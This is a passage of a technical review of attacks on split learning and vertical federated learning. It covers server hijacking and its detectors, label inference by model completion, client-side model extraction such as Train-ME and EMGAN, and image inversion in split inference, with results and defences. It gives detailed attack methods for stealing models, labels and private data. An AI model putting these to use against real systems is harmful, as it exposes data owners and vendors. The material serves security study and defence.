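On harder tasks, the client has to choose between accusing honest servers and giving a hijacking server more time. The vote takes about 520 batches on MNIST, roughly half as many as the attack needs to recover accurate digits. On CIFAR, the images the attacker had recovered by then lacked the distinguishing features of the originals. The fake batches did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, but an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 24 seconds instead of 20.

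A hijacker can try to hide by mixing its loss with the honest one, but SplitGuard caught all of these attackers too. The SplitGuard paper acknowledges a more serious weakness. A server that sees the labels can recognise a fake batch by its unusually high loss and return gradients from an honest model that it trains separately. SplitSpy is a later attack designed to evade SplitGuard. The paper that introduced it also proposes a detector that sends no fake batches and checks whether images with the same label produce more similar gradients than images with different labels.

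SplitOut is also passive. Before training starts, the client trains a copy of the whole network for one epoch on a small share of its own data and stores the gradients that reach its layers. It then compares each gradient from the server with the stored ones using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. If most of the last ten gradients are outliers, the client stops training.

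In 100 runs per dataset, using 1% of the client's data, SplitOut caught every plain hijacker, every SplitSpy attacker and every server that used hijacking to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's output). It detected them after about ten batches, the earliest its rule allows. It also caught 98% to 100% of the attackers that mixed in the honest loss, but took longer, with averages from about 11 batches on MNIST to 50 on CIFAR-100.

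These results depend on the attack starting at the beginning of training. When a test started the attack in the second epoch, the detector built from first-epoch gradients on 1% of the client's data flagged every honest run as well as every attack. With half the data, the detector separated the two perfectly, but with all the data it missed 22% of the attacks. Because a client doesn't know when an attack will start, it can't know in advance how much data to use.

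SplitOut also requires the client to know roughly the architecture of the server's part of the network and to be able to train it. When the client's copy had four residual blocks and the real network had six, the detector still caught every attack, but with 75% of the client's data it raised false alarms in 4% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100. A vendor that keeps its architecture secret would therefore make this kind of check harder for its customers.

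### Hiding the activations

A protocol can deny the server the activations it needs to train a discriminator, instead of monitoring the server. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) uses function secret sharing to divide the server's work between two servers that must not collude. The client adds a random mask to its activations before sending them. Each server holds only a share of the functions that the server part computes, and one share alone reveals nothing about the whole. Adding the two servers' results gives the correct output.

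On MNIST, the only dataset tested, the cost was high:

| | Plain split learning | With function secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, 10 epochs | 1.4 minutes | 192 minutes |
| Training traffic | 667 MB | 1,336 MB |
| Test accuracy | 99.29% | 97.26% |

The traffic figure excludes about 0.12 MB of preparatory data per batch, which would add about 560 MB over the run if every batch needs fresh keys. The paper reports that training is over seven times faster and uses less than half the traffic compared with running the entire network under secret sharing, which took around 1,200 to 1,300 minutes.

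The security claim is also weaker than the title suggests. Khan and colleagues prove that hijacking fails when the attacker controls one server and follows the protocol, but a hijacker by definition doesn't follow it. Their proof shows that one server cannot work out the full server part from its share, which a hijacker doesn't need to do because it replaces the server part with its own networks. The masking is probably the better reason to expect protection, because a single server can't train a discriminator on activations it can't read. That server could still ruin the training by returning corrupted gradients. Khan and colleagues did not run the attack against their protocol.

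### Where the attack cannot reach

Gawron and Stubbings observe that hijacking requires only that the client's part of the model be trainable. This is always true in split learning. The attack does not work on split inference, because the client's layers are frozen and the server cannot steer them. However, a product that fine-tuned its device layers on gradients from the cloud would be vulnerable.

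If a vendor wants to hide the server's part of the model, the attacker would have to be the client. The client sends no gradients in a two-part split, but it does in a U-shaped one, and Pasquini and colleagues point out that any party in a chain of splits can replace the gradients it passes on. A malicious client could therefore steer the vendor's middle layers towards a function of its choice, but this would overwrite the weights it wanted to copy.

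## Experiments with a client that completes the missing layers from a few labels

A client can also train its own replacement for the vendor's layers. In vertical federated learning, the party without labels keeps its bottom model after training, and that model has learned from gradients that depend on the other party's labels. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a few dozen labelled samples to turn such a bottom model into a complete classifier, a method they call model completion.

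### How completion works

The attacker follows the protocol throughout training, then adds layers with random weights (the "inference head") on top of its bottom model. It fine-tunes the combined model on a few labelled samples and its many unlabelled ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the labels from its employees.

The fine-tuning uses MixMatch, a method for learning from mostly unlabelled data. The current model predicts class probabilities for each unlabelled sample. MixMatch then shifts probability towards the most likely classes by raising each value to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.655, 0.275, 0.070). Next, MixMatch blends random pairs of samples, along with their labels or predictions, and trains the model to predict the blended labels. This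 works best if the bottom model already places samples of the same class close together, because a few labels can then determine the class of many nearby samples.

The completed model can label any sample whose features the attacker has, whereas UnSplit's label inference only covers training examples whose gradients the server receives.

Fu and colleagues ran experiments on six datasets with two parties. They cut each photograph down the middle and each text from Yahoo Answers (ten topics) in half, and gave each party one half. Criteo records whether people clicked on advertisements, and BHI contains images of breast tissue with and without cancer. The bottom models were ResNet-18 (a standard image network) for images, BERT (a pretrained language model) for text, and three fully connected layers for Criteo. The hidden top models had three or four fully connected layers.

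| Dataset | Attacker's labels | Shared model | Passive: training samples | Passive: new samples | Active: training samples | Active: new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.80% | 80.24% | 62.99% | 84.84% | 63.42% |
| CIFAR-100 (top five guesses) | 400 | 75.11% | 62.67% | 43.19% | 67.32% | 47.00% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.69% | 72.06% | 54.40% | 78.18% | 59.95% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 71.67% | 63.35% | 63.70% | 64.24% | 64.19% |
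| Criteo | 100 | 71.32% | 68.28% | 67.85% | 68.79% | 68.30% |
| BHI (F1 score) | 70 | 0.8340 | 0.7614 | 0.7519 | 0.7824 | 0.7673 |

(The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. The shared model's scores are for new samples.)

On the photographs, the attack does much better on the shared model's training samples than on new ones. The bottom model has already learned from the training samples' true labels, so the results on them partly measure what it memorised. The results on new samples are a better measure of whether the attacker ends up with a useful model.

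### What the trained bottom model contributes

As an own-data baseline, Fu and colleagues ran the same semi-supervised training on CIFAR-10 with a randomly initialised bottom model. With 40 labels, the baseline reached 16.83% accuracy on new images and completion reached 62.99%, closing 70% of the gap between the baseline and the shared model. With ten labels, the baseline reached 11.38% and completion reached 52.35%.

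The baseline is probably too low, because an attacker with photographs could use the image flips and crops that are normally part of MixMatch and start from a public image network instead of random weights. Fu and colleagues left out the flips and crops so that the method would also suit other kinds of data. However, the shared model is too demanding a target, because it receives both halves of every image and the attacker has only one. Raising the number of labels from 40 to 320 improved completion only from 62.99% to 63.92%, which suggests the attacker was already close to the limit of what half an image allows.

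Sun, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, provide a better comparison. In their version of the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker's completed model reached 58.02% with 400 labels, less than 1% of the total. A model trained from scratch on the same halves with all the labels reached 59.73%. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the bottom model as leaked intellectual property, since the other party paid for the labels that trained it.

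The attack weakens when the attacker has few useful features. On Criteo, a party with an eighth of the features could hardly infer labels with the passive attack. On BHI, the active attack's F1 score was still above 0.70 with eight parties but fell to about 0.64 with ten. Adding two features that overlapped with other parties' features raised the score to 0.76.

### A replacement for the top model

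The attacker completes the model to obtain labels. The new head is not a copy of the hidden layers, since it receives only the attacker's output, while the top model receives every party's. Suppose a bank and a retailer each compute a score from 0 to 10 for a customer, and the top model approves a loan if the scores add up to more than 10. The retailer, as the attacker, doesn't see the bank's score, so it can at best learn a rule such as "approve if my score is above 5" from labelled customers. This rule is often right, but it doesn't reveal how the top model weighs the bank's score.

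*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) lists completion under both label inference and model extraction. Completion is model extraction only in the loose sense that the attacker ends up with a working model. Fu and colleagues did not measure how often the completed model agrees with the shared one when both are wrong, or otherwise compare the head with the top model.

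For an attacker with only its own features, the head it trains may even be more useful than a perfect copy of the real top model. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, the real top model had learned to rely on both halves and worked badly with one. Replacing one party's output with zeros cut the shared model's accuracy from 74.53% to 51.24%, while a model trained on the remaining half alone reached 62.84%.

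The conclusion changes if the client holds all the features, as it does in ordinary split learning. A new head then takes the same input as the hidden layers and could in principle match them. Li and colleagues use the same idea in split federated learning and call it Train-ME.

### Making the shared model lean on the attacker

In the active version, the attacker also changes how its bottom model trains. A malicious optimiser compares each weight's current update direction, averaged over recent steps, with the previous one. While the two agree, it enlarges the step, up to fivefold. When the direction reverses, which suggests that the weight has overshot, it returns the step to its normal size. The attacker's features improve faster than the other party's, so the top model learns to rely on them more. The gradients it sends back then give the attacker's bottom model more information about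 the labels.

On new samples, the active version gained 5.55 points on CINIC-10 and 3.81 on CIFAR-100, but less than half a point on CIFAR-10, Yahoo Answers and Criteo. Fu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The shared model's own score changed by less than two points on every dataset, so the party with the labels would be unlikely to notice the attack from a loss of accuracy. When the honest party used the same optimiser, the attack weakened somewhat on most datasets but never failed.

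### Four defences on the gradients

The attacker receives only gradients during training, so Fu and colleagues tried four ways of making them less informative. The server could add noise, send only the largest values, combine both with random selection ("privacy-preserving deep learning"), or round the values to a small set of levels ("discreteSGD").

None of the defences worked well against the active attack. Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the shared model, and on CIFAR-10 a moderate amount made the attack stronger. On BHI, sending only a tenth of the values lowered both the attacker's and the shared model's F1 scores by about 0.30. On CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's accuracy to about 25% also reduced the shared model's accuracy from 81% to about 40% with the combined method and to about 60% with rounding. The attacker and the other participants all benefit from a well-trained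 bottom model, so a defence that only degrades training harms them all.

Encrypting the bottom model avoids this conflict. The 2024 survey points out that completion requires weights the attacker can read, so a party can't complete its bottom model if it runs that model encrypted and can't decrypt it.

Sun and colleagues propose another defence, DIMIP, which penalises the mutual information between the party's features and the labels, that is, the number of bits one reveals about the other. They report that a new classifier trained on these features does no better than guessing, even with all the labels, while the shared model loses less than 2% in accuracy. For this to work, the features must help the top model predict the labels only when combined with its other inputs. This is possible in principle, just as knowing one of two coin flips doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing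 both is enough to tell.

### Does the bottom model know the labels?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that completion instead works because the classes in standard datasets happen to match the natural groups in the data. In their view, bottom models mostly extract features and learn little about labels, which the top model handles. They support this with a proof that mutual information with the labels increases from layer to layer, with estimates of that information, and with attacks on altered tasks.

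The proof treats the network as a chain X → T₁ → … → Y, where X is one party's features, T₁ is the first layer's output and Y is the label. It starts from an identity:

I(T₁; Y) + I(X; Y | T₁) = I(X; Y) + I(T₁; Y | X)

Here I(X; Y | T₁) is the information X adds about the label Y once T₁ is known. Liu and colleagues set this term to zero because, in their chain, X affects Y only through T₁. The last term can't be negative, so they conclude that I(X; Y) ≤ I(T₁; Y).

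But the first layer computes T₁ from X alone, so X determines T₁. The last term is therefore also zero, and the two sides are equal. The same argument applies at every later layer, so the proof shows no increase for a single party.

The assumption behind it is also doubtful, because the true labels come from the data rather than the network, so a layer can discard information about them. Suppose X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and the label is whether X exceeds 2. X then carries one bit about the label. A layer that merges 2 and 3 leaves half a bit, and no later layer can restore the rest, because label information can only stay the same or fall with depth (the data-processing inequality).

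With several parties, a real increase can occur at the cut because the top model receives every party's output. The increase comes from having more features and doesn't show that the bottom models failed to learn.

The claim that bottom models contain little information about labels therefore rests on the estimates, in which the top model's largest value is 13 to 307 times the bottom model's. These ratios can't be right for true mutual information, at least when one party holds all the features. In that case, Liu and colleagues' MNIST network classifies 97.10% of digits correctly from the bottom model's output alone. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, that output must carry at least about 3.0 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, so the top model could have at most about 1.1 times as much.

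The estimator probably misses information that is spread over many numbers and can only be extracted by further layers. An attacker would have to train those layers with only a few labels, so the estimates may indicate how hard completion is, even though they don't measure all the information in the bottom model's output.

### Changing the task

Liu and colleagues trained the networks on new tasks with fewer classes, such as telling odd digits from even ones, to break the match between features and labels. Completion scores fell sharply, from 93.90% to 18.66% on MNIST. They conclude that the attack's success was "largely an illusion".

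Most of this drop comes from how they scale the scores. They divide the accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiply by the chance level of the old one. For odd and even digits, this means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so a perfect attack would score 20%, and a score of 18.66% corresponds to a plain accuracy of 93.3%. If 18.66% were the plain accuracy, the attacker could reverse every answer and be right 81% of the time.

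The same correction changes the conclusion on CIFAR-10, where one new task merges the ten classes into five pairs, such as cats with dogs. Completion's score fell from 29.62% to 23.52%, but its plain accuracy rose to 47.0%, while chance accuracy rose from 10% to 20%. The attack's gain over chance rose from 22% to 34% of the maximum possible gain.

Completion stayed above chance on every dataset and task, but a clustering attack, which groups the bottom model's outputs without fine-tuning, fell slightly below chance on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The experiments lack an own-data baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the trained bottom model contributed on either the old or the new tasks. Fu and colleagues' comparison with a random bottom model remains better evidence of that contribution. The bottom model's only training signal came from the labels, so its advantage over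 random weights came from them too, even if what it learned was fairly general.

### Moving the cut earlier

Liu and colleagues' practical advice is sounder than their explanation. They kept the number of layers in the network fixed and moved the cut towards the input, so the attacker held fewer layers.

| Dataset | Clustering: original cut | Clustering: three layers earlier | Completion: original cut | Completion: three layers earlier | Chance |
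|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.72% | 85.54% | 96.46% | 93.90% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.93% | 18.66% | 43.22% | 29.20% | 10% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.31% | 13.78% | 52.75% | 26.48% | 10% |
| SVHN | 72.96% | 20.50% | 83.94% | 64.53% | 10% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.50% | 36.33% | 79.82% | 64.65% | about 2% |

Both attacks became weaker on every dataset, and the shared model lost almost no accuracy. But Liu and colleagues' claim that three layers reduce the attacks to random guessing is true at most for the clustering attack on CINIC-10. The completion attack stayed far above chance on every dataset and barely weakened on MNIST.

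Fu and colleagues had already found the same tendency in 2022. When the attacker held only one of 23 layers on CIFAR-10, even the active attack reached about 18% accuracy. On Criteo, with one of six layers, it still reached about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They recommended keeping a complex top model on the server and limiting what the bottom models can express.

PCAT copied the client's part of the model more easily when that part was smaller, so a cut that protects the party with the labels puts the other party's layers at greater risk. Such a cut also exposes the other party's data, which is why Liu and colleagues warn against moving the cut too far.

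Nobody seems to have published a reply to their paper yet. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which appeared a month later, still describes completion as a practical way to infer labels when training language models.

### Doing without labels

*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled samples. The attacker sorts its own data into as many clusters as there are classes. To match clusters to classes, it trains a simulated model for one round under each possible assignment and compares the resulting gradient with the one from the first round of real training. It keeps the assignment with the most similar gradient and trains that model fully. In a test on breast cancer data with a hidden top model, the cosine similarity was 0.871 for the right assignment and −0.695 for the wrong one.

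Ten clusters can be assigned to ten classes in 3,628,800 ways, and testing them all would have taken about three years on the authors' computer. A shorter version handles two clusters at a time and needs only 190 models, which took 82 minutes. On MNIST, with 18 of each image's 28 columns and a hidden top model, it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the shared model.

Jiang and colleagues report that their attack is 50% to 90% more accurate than completion, but they gave completion no labelled samples, which reduces it to guessing. Most of the attack's accuracy also comes from the clustering, which was already 88.7% accurate on MNIST. Choosing among the 3.6 million ways to assign digits to clusters extracts at most 22 bits from the server's gradients, so the attack reveals very little about the hidden layers. An attacker could get the same information by looking at a few images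 from each cluster and naming the digits.

The attack also requires the hidden top model to start with positive weights, so that the attacker's invented top layer passes back gradients with the same signs as the hidden model's. Common initialisation methods draw both positive and negative weights, so an ordinary server would not meet this condition.

Gradient noise and compression did little to stop the attack. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the server secretly swap the class names before training and swap them back when it makes predictions. An attacker with no labels would then have to guess which class is which, unless the class sizes differ enough to identify them by counting. Swapping the names would not stop completion, because the attacker's labelled samples already have the real ones.

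## Experiments with a client that asks the server for gradients

A client in split federated learning can copy the hidden layers more easily than a party without labels in vertical federated learning can, because the client holds every feature of its samples and chooses the labels it sends. Li, Rakin and colleagues designed five attacks for such a client in their 2023 paper on model extraction.

The attacker joins the training like any other client. It knows the client part exactly, because it receives the averaged weights. It also knows the server part's architecture and loss function, but not its weights. The server returns no predictions, so the attacker can't use them to copy the model, which is the usual method against a model behind a public interface. The server can't withhold gradients as easily, because honest clients need them to update their own layers.

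### Five attacks

Two of the attacks need no data. In Craft-ME ("ME" stands for model extraction), the client picks a label y and starts from a random image x. It sends the image's activation a, receives the gradient g = ∂L/∂a, carries it back through its own layers to the pixels, and moves each pixel against it:

x ← x − η (∂a/∂x)ᵀ g,

where η is the step size. After enough steps, the server part assigns the image to class y with a low loss. The client collects such images for every class and trains a stand-in for the server part on them. Each image costs as many queries as it takes steps. The images also tend to end up well inside their classes, where the loss is low, so they say little about where the boundaries between classes run.

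In GAN-ME, the client trains a generator that turns random noise and a label into an image. To do this, it backpropagates the server's gradient one stage further, into the generator's weights. The client can then produce any number of images. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes a similar attack called MEGEX, which takes its gradients from published explanations. Earlier data-free attacks had to estimate gradients from many predictions.

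GM-ME, or gradient matching, needs some labelled images. The client trains a stand-in f̃_s whose gradients resemble the server's, by reducing

‖∂L(f̃_s(a), y)/∂a − g‖².

A gradient contains far more information than a label. If the client holds the first six layers of a standard VGG-11, an image network with eight convolutions and three fully connected layers, each gradient for a CIFAR-10 image consists of at least 2,048 numbers. Copying a fixed model can therefore take far fewer queries with gradients than with labels. *SoK* cites an experiment in which a copy of a small MNIST network reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

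Train-ME uses no gradient queries. The client keeps its own layers and trains new server layers on its labelled images, as in model completion, except that the client has all the features.

SoftTrain-ME adds soft labels, which are class probabilities instead of a single correct answer. As *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* describes it, the client asks for the gradient with the true label and with incorrect ones, and computes the soft labels from the results. In principle it can find them exactly. If s_c is the score of class c and p_c its probability, the gradient for label y is g_y = Σ p_c ∇s_c − ∇s_y. Weighting each gradient by its class's probability and adding them up gives

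Σ p_y g_y = 0.

This holds for a server part of any depth. The client knows the gradients and can solve for the probabilities, unless the gradients have further linear dependencies. In the three-class example from the mathematical results, 0.245 g_1 + 0.665 g_2 + 0.090 g_3 is zero.

A server that blocks predictions but returns a gradient for each sample can still reveal the predictions. Recovering them takes one query per class for each image, or 10,000 queries for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ideally with all ten copies of an activation in one batch. The benefit may be small for images that the shared model has trained on, because the model usually gives one class almost all of the probability, so the soft label hardly differs from the ordinary one.

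### How much the client part gives away

Li, Rakin and colleagues first attacked a pretrained model, whose server part hardly changes during the attack. Their VGG-11 scored 91.89% on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had 1,000 labelled images. Training a whole network on those images alone gave 49.64%. Train-ME did much better:

| Server layers | What the client already holds (standard VGG-11) | Copy accuracy with Train-ME | Share of the gap closed |
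|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All eight convolutions, one fully connected layer | 92.05% | 100% |
| 5 | Six convolutions | 90.82% | 97% |
| 8 | Three convolutions | 70.28% | 49% |

When the server held two layers, the copy scored slightly higher than the original. The client already had every convolution, so it only had to train a small classifier on features learned from other people's images. When the server held five layers, the client had about half of the network's convolution weights. With eight, it had about 4% of them and had to learn most of the network from 1,000 images.

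Train-ME makes no gradient queries, so a vendor can't prevent this result by protecting its gradients. The information leaks through the client part of the model, which every participant must receive.

As in the PCAT experiments, a public image network would probably raise the own-data baseline. It might even be more useful than the client part when the server has eight layers. The result for five layers is more convincing, because the copy came within about a point of the original.

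### When the server part keeps changing

The gradients for a given input keep changing while the server part trains from scratch. Suppose a gradient reveals a single server weight, which is 2 at the first query and 3 at the second. A stand-in trained to match both gradients settles near 2.5, which was not the weight at either query and is not the final weight.

Li, Rakin and colleagues found that their attacks became much weaker in this setting. Their text gives an accuracy of about 86% for five server layers, but their table lists that figure for two. *EMGAN*, a 2024 follow-up by an overlapping team (Li, Chen and colleagues), reports that with five server layers GAN-ME, the best of the earlier attacks without data, reached only 45.45% accuracy on a VGG-11 that scored about 89%.

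*EMGAN* introduces an improved attack of the same name, which uses the changing gradients to train a generator instead of training the stand-in to match them. In each batch, the generator produces images for chosen labels, and the attacker updates it with the server's gradients. The attacker then runs the images through the current client part and trains the stand-in on the results with the ordinary loss. This starts in the first epoch, so the stand-in is trained on images from every stage of training, whereas GAN-ME trained its stand-in only after split training had finished, on the generator's latest images.

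Li, Chen and colleagues found that this variety matters. When they started the stand-in at epoch 50, 100 or 150 of 200, it improved quickly but levelled off at a lower accuracy. This may be partly because the attacker's learning rate drops at epochs 60, 120 and 160. If a late stand-in follows the same schedule, it trains for fewer epochs in smaller steps. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem and shows that changing gradients can help an attacker that is present from the start. Both stand-ins started in the first epoch, and the one whose generator received changing gradients learned more slowly but ended up more accurate than the one whose generator received consistent gradients.

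Two further steps make the images more varied. Within an epoch, a single generator tends to produce nearly identical images for each class, a failure known as mode collapse. EMGAN therefore rotates among ten generators. It also mixes images, a step called ProperMix:

x_mix = clip(x_gen + α x_real, −1, 1).

x_gen is a generated image, x_real is one of the attacker's own images, and α is a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. Clipping keeps the pixel values in range. An attacker without data uses a second generated image in place of x_real. The client also sends the mixtures to the server, and the returned gradients train the generator to produce images that the server part still recognises after mixing.

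### What the gradients add

The main tests used five clients, one of them malicious, with six layers on the client and five on the server.

| Attack on VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | With 50 labelled images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 71.71% (Train-ME) | 45.45% (GAN-ME) |
| Starting in the first epoch | 76.45% | 74.06% |
| Adding one generator | 79.47% | already included |
| Using ten generators | 80.53% | 75.45% |
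| Adding ProperMix (full EMGAN) | 83.65% | 81.25% |
| Original model | 90.06% | 89.18% |

Without images, EMGAN closes 90% of the gap between guessing and the original model, and GAN-ME closes 45%. Most of the improvement comes from starting early. This is the best evidence that a client can use gradient queries alone to get a working copy of the server's part of a model while that part is still training, although the client also has the first six layers.

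The paper gives no baseline for an attacker who trains only on their own 50 images. That baseline should lie between guessing and the 49.64% that 1,000 images gave in the earlier paper, so EMGAN closes between 84% and 92% of the gap. But much of this gain doesn't depend on gradient queries. Training new layers from the first epoch on the attacker's own images already gives 76.45%, and the generators and mixing add 7.2 points.

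That advantage shrinks quickly as the attacker gets more data. With 100 images, EMGAN reached 84.35% and early training without a generator reached 82.00%. With 200, they reached 85.85% and 84.56%. Plain Train-ME reached 83.35% with 200 images, about the same as EMGAN with 50, so labelling another 150 images helps the attacker about as much as the ten generators, the mixing and the early start combined.

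Li, Chen and colleagues say their attack becomes weaker as the number of classes grows and as the server holds more layers.

### Uneven data and more clients

In practice, clients often hold different kinds of data. When each client had images of only two of the ten classes, EMGAN reached 19.49% with 50 images and 65.47% without any. The paper calls this surprising, but it follows from how EMGAN chooses labels. When the attacker has data, EMGAN takes the labels for its generated images from the attacker's own samples, so the stand-in never trains on the other classes. An attacker with two classes can therefore score at most 20% on a balanced test. The results with four, six and eight classes per client (36.17%, 51.92% and 69.64%) are also below their limits of 40%, 60% and 80%.

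When the attacker has no data, EMGAN draws its labels from all ten classes. An attacker with images from only two classes could do the same and use its real images as a supplement. Uneven data therefore seems to offer a vendor little protection against this attack.

The attack may be easier to notice in this setting, however, because the generated images also train the shared model. With two classes per client, the shared model's accuracy was 63.25% when the attacker had no data and 70.66% when it had 50 images. In the test without data, the copy was more accurate than the model it copied, perhaps because the copy trained evenly on all ten classes.

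Longer training seems to help the attacker, but more clients alone do not. Results improved as the number of clients grew, and with 50 clients the copies reached 87.99% with data and 87.66% without, within four points of the originals. However, the larger groups also trained for longer, from 200 epochs with five clients to 2,000 with 50, because only some of the clients took part in each epoch. When ten clients all took part in each of 200 epochs, the copies reached only 78.28% with data and 76.92% without, less than with five clients.

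### Defences for the server

Li, Rakin and colleagues proposed L1 regularisation, which adds the absolute values of the client part's weights to the training loss. This pushes many of the weights to zero and makes the client part less capable. It weakens the features a thief would use, but the shared model depends on them too. Li, Chen and colleagues report that the defence significantly reduces accuracy.

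They propose withholding gradients instead. The attacker's training loss is usually much lower than an honest client's, because its generator learns to produce images with a low loss and its few real images are easy to memorise. The server therefore returns gradients only when a client's loss exceeds some multiple of the average. This reduced the accuracy of EMGAN's copy to 38% without images and to 75% with them. (The paper gives the attacker 1% of the data here, but the size of the drop fits the 50-image attack, which uses 0.1%.)

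The second figure is almost the same as an attacker reaches by training early on 50 images without a generator. The defence thus appears to remove the attacker's gain from the gradients but not the information that the client part leaks. It also fails when honest clients have little data, because their losses are low too. Clients often have little data in applications that run on many phones.

An attacker might also get round the threshold by sending a low-loss image with the wrong label, which makes the loss high. With two classes, the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions:

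g_1 = −(p_2/p_1) g_2.

The attacker could reverse the gradient for the wrong label and use it to train its generator. With more classes, it would have to combine the gradients for several wrong labels. The published test does not appear to include an attacker that adapts this way.

A server could also send no gradients at all. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes StreamSL, a system that freezes the client part so that clients only compute activations and never wait for gradients. StreamSL is designed for speed. It would also stop every attack that relies on gradient queries, but Train-ME would still work.

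*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) aims to let owners prove that a model is theirs if it is stolen. A watermark in the server part's weights would be hard to use against Train-ME, because the thief trains new server layers and never has the marked ones.

### One cut, two secrets

The simplest protection for the server part is to give clients fewer layers. When Li, Chen and colleagues moved the cut from six client layers to five, four and three, the copies became less accurate and agreed less often with the original. But with fewer client layers, the server can more easily reconstruct the client's images from their activations.

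Their choice of cut shows that protecting the client's images conflicts with protecting the server's model. They give the client the fewest layers for which the mean squared error of reconstructed images exceeds 0.025. For VGG-11, that means six layers on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. With six layers on the client, however, an attacker could copy the pretrained server part almost completely using 1,000 images. With three, Train-ME closed only half of the gap, but the reconstruction error was below the privacy threshold.

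Training a small client part to resist reconstruction can ease the conflict. ResSFL, an earlier method by some of the same people, does this, but the model's owner needs a dataset from a similar domain for preparatory training. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest designing the two protections together.

The threshold also assumes an honest server. If the server might send false gradients, moving the cut deeper would expose more of the vendor's model while doing little to protect the client's data, because feature-space hijacking hardly weakens at deeper cuts.

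### Transformers

These experiments all use convolutional image networks, and the evidence for transformers is much thinner. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* sorts attacks on split language models into seven classes, from recovering text to planting backdoors, but none of them is a client copying the server's layers. Recent work on stealing parts of split models also tends to study theft by the server. For example, *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a server can copy a client's bottom model.

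*Split Adaptation for Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for a transformer. In its scheme, the server gives the client the first two thirds of an image transformer, with the weights rounded to 8 bits, and keeps the last third. The client sends noisy activations for a few labelled images, and the server uses them to adapt the model to the client's task.

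To see what a client could steal, they trained a small classifier on the layers it receives. On CIFAR-100, this reached 26.34%, compared with 81.98% for the full scheme with five images per class. Adding final layers from another model raised the result to 30.65%. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, the two attempts reached 13.45% and 10.15%, compared with 35.31%. (On a third dataset, of clip art, the comparison is slightly unfair. The full scheme's 71.13% matches its result with ten images per class, and with five it scored 65.03%.)

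Wang and colleagues conclude that the scheme largely protects the model. But the rounding added almost no protection, since a classifier on the unrounded layers reached 26.53%. Any protection came from the missing third of the network, which the attacks did little to replace. Neither attack trained a stand-in for the missing layers, as Train-ME does, or adjusted the layers the client already had.

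The scheme also gives the client the model's outputs, which split federated learning does not. The server sends them so that the client can compute the loss itself and keep the labels private. A client could use these outputs as soft labels to train a stand-in model, without having to infer them from gradients.

The soft-label calculation would be harder for language models. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but its last layer computes all their scores from only 768 numbers. The gradients for different tokens therefore have many linear dependencies, so the equation Σ p_y g_y = 0 no longer determines the probabilities.

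An attacker may not need gradient queries if the server is fine-tuning a public model. Attacks that recover text from split language models already use the public weights in place of the hidden layers, assuming that fine-tuning changes them little. A client could start from the same weights and would then only have to steal the change made by fine-tuning. If the vendor's model is unpublished, the attacker has no public weights to start from, but nobody seems to have tested how well gradient queries would work against such a model.

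## Experiments on split inference, where the layers are frozen

Most of the attacks described so far stop working once training ends, because they depend on gradients. The server can't hijack the client's layers, which no longer learn, and it no longer computes gradients for the client to match. Each side now holds a fixed function, and a very large number of activations may pass between them over the life of a product.

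In split inference, a client that wants to copy the server's layers no longer receives gradients, its best source of information, and sees at most the final output. However, the weights are frozen, so old outputs stay useful. The client can also send arbitrary numbers in place of a real activation, which a customer of an ordinary public interface can't do. It can still use Train-ME, which doesn't need gradients.

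The mathematical results showed that activations from unknown inputs leave the client part's weights ambiguous, however many activations the server collects. A server that wants to copy the client part therefore needs further knowledge, and the experiments differ mainly in how much they assume. In some, the server knows the client part's weights. In others, the attacker can run its own inputs through the client part, or has only the server part and some labelled data.

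### Servers that know the device's layers

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, point out that companies often download a trained network and deploy it unchanged. The server may then have the client part's weights too. To recover an image from its activation a, it searches for the x that minimises

‖f_c(x) − a‖² + λ TV(x),

where TV is the penalty on rough images that UnSplit also uses. This is the image half of UnSplit's search, with the true weights in place of guessed ones.

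He and colleagues trained a network with six convolutions on CIFAR-10. The structural similarity between the recovered and original images was 0.996 after one convolution, 0.694 after four and 0.163 after six. They treat images that score below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

*Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (Dong, Yin and colleagues, 2022) inverts much later layers in deeper networks, again using the client part's weights but no real images. The attack inverts the client part one block at a time. For each block, it trains a small network to turn the block's output back into its input, and adjusts it so that the whole chain of inverses returns the original image. It also runs the recovered image through the client part again and penalises any difference from the original features.

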